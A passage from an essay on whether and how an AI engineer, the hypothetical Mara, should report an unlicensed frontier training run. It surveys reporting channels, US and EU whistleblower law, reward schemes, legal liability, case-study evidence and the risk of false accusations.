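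Davis explains better why Mara should accept a greater sacrifice than a stranger would. But it would be odd if the cleaner, having overheard that the run might endanger a city, had no duty even to make an anonymous phone call. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* could explain such a duty. It argues that someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students has an obligation to report it, and becomes complicit by keeping silent. This may stretch the idea of complicity further than necessary. The cleaner's duty is easier to explain as a duty to prevent grave harm when doing so requires little sacrifice. Mara has that duty too, as well as the one that comes from having built the pipeline.

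### Whom she could tell

Mara's country is invented, so the comparison below uses American and European law.

| Channel | Whom the law protects, and for what | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or board | In California and New York, employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law | The founder may destroy evidence, or dismiss her and give another reason |
| Regulator | The same employees; in the EU, workers who report breaches of certain EU laws | The regulator may be slow, and in a small team the founder can guess who told it |
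| Law enforcement | The same employees; punishing someone for telling a federal officer the truth about a federal crime is itself a crime | Prosecutors may use her own account against her |
| Legislature | In New York, employees who tell a legislator; in California, those who give evidence to an official inquiry | Legislators can hold hearings but can rarely order a company to stop, and someone may leak her name |
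| Press | Very few private employees in the United States; in the EU, people who meet strict conditions | She may lose her anonymity, and dangerous details may get out |

The regulator is the obvious choice for Mara, because it refused the licence and can inspect the chips. If she thinks the founder is about to wipe the records, the police may be better, since they can get a search warrant. A legislator becomes useful if the regulator does nothing.

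A newspaper can draw attention to a danger that officials have ignored, but it can't stop a training run. *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, warns that media exposure can destroy whatever anonymity a source was promised. Delmas (2015) thinks that leaking government secrets is presumptively wrong, though the wrongdoing it exposes can sometimes justify it. Mara would be revealing a company's secret, not a state's, so her leak needs less justification. She still has little reason to go to a newspaper before she has told the regulator.

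Even a good law may not help an employee who can't prove why she lost her job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

### American law in December 2026

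California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, contains the only American protections written specifically for AI workers, and they would not help Mara. They cover employees of companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the founder's run would use 3% of that. They also cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, not someone who builds data pipelines. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) reports that internet freedom advocates say the law no longer protects whistleblowers effectively.

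An employee covered by SB 53 may report a specific and substantial danger to the public only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. She may also report that the company has violated SB 53.

The critics have a strong point about dangers that are still lawful, since an OpenAI engineer who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face might have had no crime to report. Mara's case is easier because the run is illegal. California's ordinary whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects nearly any employee who tells a supervisor or a public agency about a suspected breach of state or federal law, and it doesn't require the breach to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

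From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report incidents, but it does not appear to contain its own employee protections. A worker there would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers breaches of the law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Under section 740, an employee is generally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, unless she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. That exception makes it more sensible than De George's rule. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, has opened a confidential portal and invited AI workers to use it, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

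No federal statute specifically protects private-sector AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in September 2026 he tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal AI law, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration, but it offers no rewards for reporting.

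The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That amendment must compete with other proposals, since legislators were pushing in November to add stricter chip controls to the same bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would also protect whistleblowers. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, so a small company with $16 million of chips would be exempt.

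### European law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026. A worker may report to the authorities without first telling her employer. She needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, but her motive is irrelevant. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

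However, since the AI Act largely exempts research, an engineer who reported a training run for a model that was never meant for release might need another law to protect her. Some national laws go further than the Directive requires.

The Directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances. A person may go public if she has first reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. She may also go public without reporting to the authorities first if they are unlikely to deal with the breach properly, for example because somebody may destroy the evidence or they are colluding with the wrongdoer.

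The authorities normally have up to three months to tell Mara what they have done. If she reported on day 60 and they took the full three months, she would hear back on about day 150, when the run would have finished nearly 88% of its computation. A regulator that receives reports about AI training needs to act much faster than the Directive requires.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The United States has no settled programme that pays people specifically for reporting breaches of chip export controls. The closest is the Treasury's anti-money-laundering programme, which by law can pay 10 to 30% of the penalties for breaches of sanctions and certain banking rules, including penalties that other agencies collect because of the same tip. A person who reports a chip smuggler could earn a reward if the smuggler had also breached sanctions or those banking rules. The National Whistleblower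 Center, an American non-profit, was still campaigning in October 2026 for the regulations needed to run the programme properly.

In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a reward scheme specifically for reporting export-control violations. Townhall reports that the Justice Department ordered new whistleblower incentives on 1 October 2026, but they are aimed at fraud, so a tip about smuggling might not qualify. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, but only if somebody has cheated the government of money.

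### Protection from dismissal is not immunity

A law against retaliation restricts employers, but it does not stop a prosecutor from charging the whistleblower for her own part in the crime. The EU Directive leaves that liability to ordinary law, though it gives whistleblowers some protection from liability for obtaining and disclosing the information.

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS, told the US government how the Swiss bank helped rich Americans evade tax. He also pleaded guilty to conspiracy, because he had taken part and, prosecutors said, had not told them about his own dealings with his biggest client. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. The tax authorities paid him a reward of $104 million in 2012, soon after his release. Few whistleblowers will receive that much, but many could make his mistake of reporting what others did and leaving out what they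 did themselves.

Mara is in a better position, since she did nothing knowingly wrong before day 60. If she has kept the pipeline running for weeks after that, then before she gives a full account, her lawyer should ask prosecutors for a written promise not to charge her, though they may refuse. Confessing fully to the authorities can also help her defence, because courts have long accepted this as a way of withdrawing from a conspiracy.

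The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers in the United States a narrow immunity. They are not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or posts on the internet.

### Reporting without spreading the danger

Mara can prove the breach without revealing how to train the model. The regulator needs to know who is training it, where the chips are, how many there are, when the run began and that it has no licence. An inspector can calculate that 512 H100s running at 40% of their peak for 60 days have passed 10^24 FLOP. Mara does not need to send the training code, the data or the model, and sending the model would create a second copy that someone could steal.

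If she has found a specific danger, such as text about growing pathogens in the training data, she can describe it in general terms and tell inspectors where the files are, so that they can examine them in a secure place. She should ask her lawyer which documents she may legally copy, and leave the originals where they are.

Boot's *Obligatory Whistleblowing* defends a similar restraint for people who disclose government wrongdoing. He thinks someone can be obliged to remedy a wrong, and that whistleblowing may be the most effective way to do so, but that the whistleblower must still act in the public interest and minimise harm. A duty to report the run therefore doesn't include a duty to publish everything the engineer knows about it.

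### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, going through interviews, news reports and academic studies, and recorded up to 58 facts. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range. For example, retaliation occurred in 57% of cases if none of the unclear ones involved it, and in 67% if all of them did.

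| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Whistleblower complicit in the wrong | 20–33% |

Mara should take these risks seriously, but the percentages don't measure her own risk. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The sample also includes only famous cases in which the disclosure had some effect. The figures may overstate retaliation, because firing a whistleblower gets more news coverage than thanking one. They may also understate it, because nobody hears about people whose employers silenced them quickly. Beri and Baker acknowledge these biases.

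The complicity figure bears on Davis's theory because one would expect more than a third of whistleblowers to be complicit if they were generally deeply involved in the wrongdoing. At least 90% were insiders, but a person can be closely involved in a project, as Mara was, without being to blame for it. The study fits the weaker claim that whistleblowers are usually insiders better than the claim that most of them are escaping their own guilt.

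Half of the 30 first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. People evidently try internal channels and often give up on them, though a list of famous cases would leave out problems that a manager quietly fixed. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was soon enough for most of them because the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, but Mara has 111 days.

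Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The typical organisation in the sample had tens of thousands of employees. If only three people at Mara's company know that the licence is missing, leaving her name off the report may not protect her for long.

### Finding covert projects

In his June 2026 paper on enforcing research restrictions, Scher ranks eight measures against covert projects and puts whistleblowers first, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and searches. He based the ranking on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, not on a test. It is plausible because research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme does, and the researchers know what they are working on.

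A secret also becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is 41% with five people and 88% with 20. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower. A founder can tell fewer people, as Mara's founder did, but then has to deceive the rest, and any of them may find out.

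Scher wants governments to set up secure, anonymous reporting channels and offer strong incentives to use them. His model is the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects because of a tip, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers from countries that might run secret projects, and to their families. He thinks leaders should say publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. In 1973 the head of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter.

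Beri and Baker would add advisers for worried employees to consult before deciding whether to report. Such advice may matter as much as money. In their sample, at least 27% of whistleblowers had some financial motive and at least 87% had a moral one, although few had any prospect of a reward. Someone in Mara's position may mainly need an adviser to tell her whether what she has seen is a breach.

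### False accusations

A mistaken report can lead to an innocent person losing their job or reputation. The unilateralist's curse makes such reports more likely, because any employee can accuse a project and the most suspicious one will do so first. If 20 employees each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that a lawful run was criminal, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of them did.

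This is a strong argument against going straight to the press but a weak one against a confidential report, because in a report the employee asks somebody else to decide. The regulator can check its own records for a licence before it questions anyone. Mara can help by reporting what she saw and how she knows it, and by leaving out guesses about the founder's motives.

Regulators already deal with many useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, although a tip can be true without earning a reward. Beri and Baker argue that false tips will not discourage companies from obeying the law as long as they rarely lead to penalties. They are right about deterrence, but an investigation can hurt people even if it clears them, so regulators should keep the names of those under investigation confidential until they have found evidence of wrongdoing.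 POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* points out that a report that is partly wrong may still warn of a real threat or uncover related misconduct. For example, Mara might be wrong about the licence but right about the front company.

### A culture of informing

East Germany's secret police had well over 150,000 unofficial informers in 1989, and people there learned to be careful about what they said to friends. A laboratory where everyone reports everyone would be unpleasant and probably less safe, because engineers need to be able to say "I think I broke something" without wondering who will pass it on.

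Aviation shows how to keep that candour. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. Pilots who promptly report that they accidentally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes. AI laboratories could treat honest mistakes the same way and reserve whistleblowing for serious wrongs that the people in charge are hiding or refuse to fix.

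At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have been motivated partly by a grudge. A grudge is unattractive, but it doesn't make a report false, and an investigator can check the report against the records. Mara also wouldn't be the one who destroyed trust at her company, since the founder had been lying to her for 60 days.

### Reporting to an unjust state

The nurse who keeps quiet about doctors secretly treating a persecuted minority is right not to report them, because the police would use her report to do a grave wrong. So a duty to report depends on what the authorities are likely to do with the information. If Mara had good evidence that officials would seize the model and finish training it as a weapon, telling them could increase the danger.

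She would then have to look for someone else to tell, such as a court, an opposition legislator or a newspaper. Telling a foreign government would be much riskier, because her own might treat it as espionage. If no disclosure would reduce the danger, she might be right to take her pipeline offline openly and say nothing to the state.

Even a government that is unjust in many ways can be the right one to report a danger to. Mara would need a reason to think that this regulator would misuse this report, and a general distrust of officials isn't one. All she knows about the regulator is that it read the founder's application and refused it.
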